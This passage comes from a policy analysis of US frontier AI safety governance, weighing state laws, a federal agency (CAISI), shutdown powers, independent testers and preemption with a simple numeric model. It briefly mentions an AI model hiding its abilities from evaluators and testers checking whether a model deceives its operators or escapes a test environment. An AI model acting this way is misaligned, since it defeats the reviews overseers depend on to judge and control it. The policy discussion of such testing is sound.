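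The remedy would also have to fit the danger. A developer with a narrow jailbreak might only have to patch it and monitor use, while a more serious weakness could justify limiting who has access. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would already have results from its earlier review and would only be checking one new claim. That is plausible for a jailbreak, which testers can try to reproduce, but less so for a model that has been hiding its abilities, since the earlier results would then be misleading.

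### Making national functions last

#### Laws, budgets and staff

President Trump revoked Biden's order on reporting AI safety tests within hours of returning to office. A statute is harder to remove because both chambers of Congress have to vote to repeal it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has lasted through 13 presidents. But a president can decline to enforce a statute. Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for most of 2025.

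A safeguard therefore also needs an agency with enough money and staff to carry it out. According to Rasser, CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year. He also wants the NSA and the national laboratories to lend it experts, and its leaders to serve fixed, staggered terms.

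The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows the limits of such protections. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve so that it would not depend on a yearly vote. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024, but it had ruled in 2020 that Congress could not stop a president from firing the bureau's single director. In 2025, the protected funding did not prevent the bureau's acting head from telling most of its staff to stop work and declining its next payment. Congress then cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half.

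Rasser would also make the agency's statute expire unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date limits abuse but makes the agency easier to abandon, since opponents only have to block the renewal vote. The Defense Production Act is again days from expiring, even though most members of both parties support it.

Some preparation needs no new legal power. Egan and colleagues recommend that agencies write contingency plans for AI emergencies and rehearse them regularly with companies and nonprofits. They also want officials to draft a plan for compulsory testing in case developers stop cooperating. Such plans cost little and would raise n without giving anyone a new power to abuse, but a new administration can ignore them.

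#### Second testers

Independent testers can check the government's findings and continue some of its work if the government stops. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants both government and private groups to test frontier models continuously. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), one of her committee's aides suggested that tests for nuclear or biological weapons risks might need national security expertise, while private testers could check whether a model deceives its operators or escapes from a test environment.

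That division leaves the government as the only judge of the most secret dangers, unless some independent testers have security clearances. The closest precedent is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the US government on secret military questions since 1960. Its members have jobs elsewhere, so they can give unwelcome advice without risking their livelihoods. But the Pentagon ended JASON's contract in 2019, and the group survived because the National Nuclear Security Administration agreed to fund it. Cleared AI testers would also depend on government funding, and officials could revoke their clearances. Several agencies should therefore sponsor the testers, so that no single official can shut them out.

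The practical work would also be considerable. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that agencies lack a workable way to share secrets with people who test models. She thinks sharing intelligence may be harder than gathering it.

Allied governments can act as second testers, and much of that work does not require American clearances, but they add little protection if they accept the first tester's results. Aviation offers an encouraging precedent. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union a day later, and the US Federal Aviation Administration a day after that. Before the crashes, however, foreign regulators had largely relied on the American agency's approval of the aircraft.

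This is a difficulty for Rasser's plan, in which the United States and its allies would recognise each other's security reviews. Mutual recognition would spare developers from repeating the same test in ten countries. He concedes that most allied institutes lack the model access, computing power and staff with security clearances for a full review, so in practice they would mostly accept American results. Britain, at least, should keep running its own tests. Any agreement should also guarantee foreign testers model access during an American export order, which the UK's institute lacked in June.

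#### State reports and courts

States can already refer an incident to a federal agency, but the agency has no duty to respond. Congress could require an agency to review any serious report from a state and publish a decision by a deadline. The Clean Air Act has a similar requirement: a state affected by pollution from another state can petition the Environmental Protection Agency, which normally has 60 days to decide. But the agency can take much longer. Maryland petitioned in November 2016 about power plants in five other states, and the agency did not refuse until autumn 2018.

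Even a late refusal gives a state something to challenge in court, which it lacks when an agency ignores a letter. An AI version would also need a secure way to send the reports. Under SB 53, only state staff with a specific need to know may see reports about internal use, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

Courts are much better at stopping a government from abusing its powers than at making it resume a function it has abandoned. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than eight weeks later. Legion LegalTech hoped for a similar result against the June order and, Rasser notes, invoked the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before officials claim a power of great economic or political importance. That argument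 no longer works once Congress clearly grants the power, so a new shutdown statute would need its own limits on it.

Courts can rarely help when an agency does nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress can write a duty specific enough for judges to enforce, such as a deadline for answering a state's report, but this is hard to do for a judgement about whether a model is too dangerous to run.

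### States first, Washington first or both together

#### States first

Supporters of a states-first strategy want to strengthen state laws now and turn to Congress later. Their best opportunity is in California. The state's proposed shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

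If the new power raised the share of an emergency stop that a state could cover from 0.1 to 0.4, the gap would fall from 0.465 to 0.36, a larger improvement than raising n to 0.6. But a state shutdown order would be easier to challenge in court than a disclosure law, because it would affect users everywhere. If the order's chance of surviving a challenge were only 0.4, the gap would fall only to 0.42.

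This strategy suits people who expect dangerous models soon and little from Washington before the next president takes office in January 2029. Even in California, a law passed in 2027 would normally not take effect until January 2028, though lawmakers can make one effective immediately with a two-thirds vote. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI developers, has urged Governor Newsom to call a special session instead of waiting.

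State laws can also shape federal ones. Bullock found that parts of the Great American AI Act copy SB 53 almost word for word. A state law may therefore be worth passing even if Congress later displaces it.

#### One federal framework first

OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the main rules of the three state laws nationwide and stop states from regulating the same risks. Bullock does not accept such broad preemption, but he gives the strongest reason to put federal work first. If AI becomes a serious national security problem, the federal government will almost certainly have to manage it, because states have far less expertise and can't run national security projects. An agency needs years to build that expertise, so it should start before an emergency.

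This strategy makes the most sense for people who expect the most dangerous models to be at least several years away, because a new agency would have time to learn its job. They also need to believe that later administrations will use the agency well. Bullock thinks a federal statute might be worthwhile even if the current Commerce Department carried it out badly, since a more willing administration could use the statute's powers immediately.

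Congress can cancel a state law in a day, but it can't create a working regulator that quickly. Khan expects the federal tests in OpenAI's plan to take years to develop. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, for example. She also notes that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. If Congress preempted state laws before a federal regulator was working, there could be a long period with neither state nor federal safeguards.

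OpenAI's plan would also require CAISI to test models before release, but wouldn't let it block them. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an administration could defeat the safeguard by understaffing the agency. Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block or reverse a release after a failed test. That would protect better against a dangerous model, but an administration that misused the power could do more harm.

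In the model, complete preemption reduces *a* to zero, and the gap becomes 1 − *n*. To leave disclosure no worse off, Congress would have to raise *n*, the chance of federal performance, from 0.5 to 0.78. For the emergency stop, *n* would only have to reach 0.535. It therefore makes sense to trade away state powers that hardly exist for a federal emergency power, but to demand much more for the disclosure laws.

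#### Both together

Congress could also set national minimum standards and let states add to them. On November 19, 2026, three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and create a "targeted emergency authority" over dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, press release, 2026) calls the plan "a floor – not a ceiling". Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, supports it partly because it leaves room for her state's rules.

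In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for binding federal standards on the same terms. If a law like this raised n to 0.7 and left state laws alone, the disclosure gap would fall to 0.132. If it raised n by the same amount but preempted state laws completely, the gap would be 0.3.

This gives the best result in the model but is the hardest to pass, because Trump can veto a bill that leaves state laws in place. The strategy suits people who are unsure how soon dangerous models will arrive or who will govern in 2029, and who think enough Republicans will accept stronger state laws. It also divides advocates' time between Washington and the state capitals, which a large coalition can manage more easily than a small group.

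ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* offers a compromise for negotiators who can't avoid preemption. States would keep full authority until Congress had passed and implemented a strong federal framework, and would then lose authority only over the specific tasks it covered. Congress could write this into a bill by delaying preemption until the federal agency has published its standards, hired its testers and completed its first reviews. The bill could also restore state authority if the agency stopped doing the work. Courts would need clear measures of whether it had stopped, such as missed reviews or staffing below a set minimum, because an administration that had abandoned the job would be unlikely to admit it.
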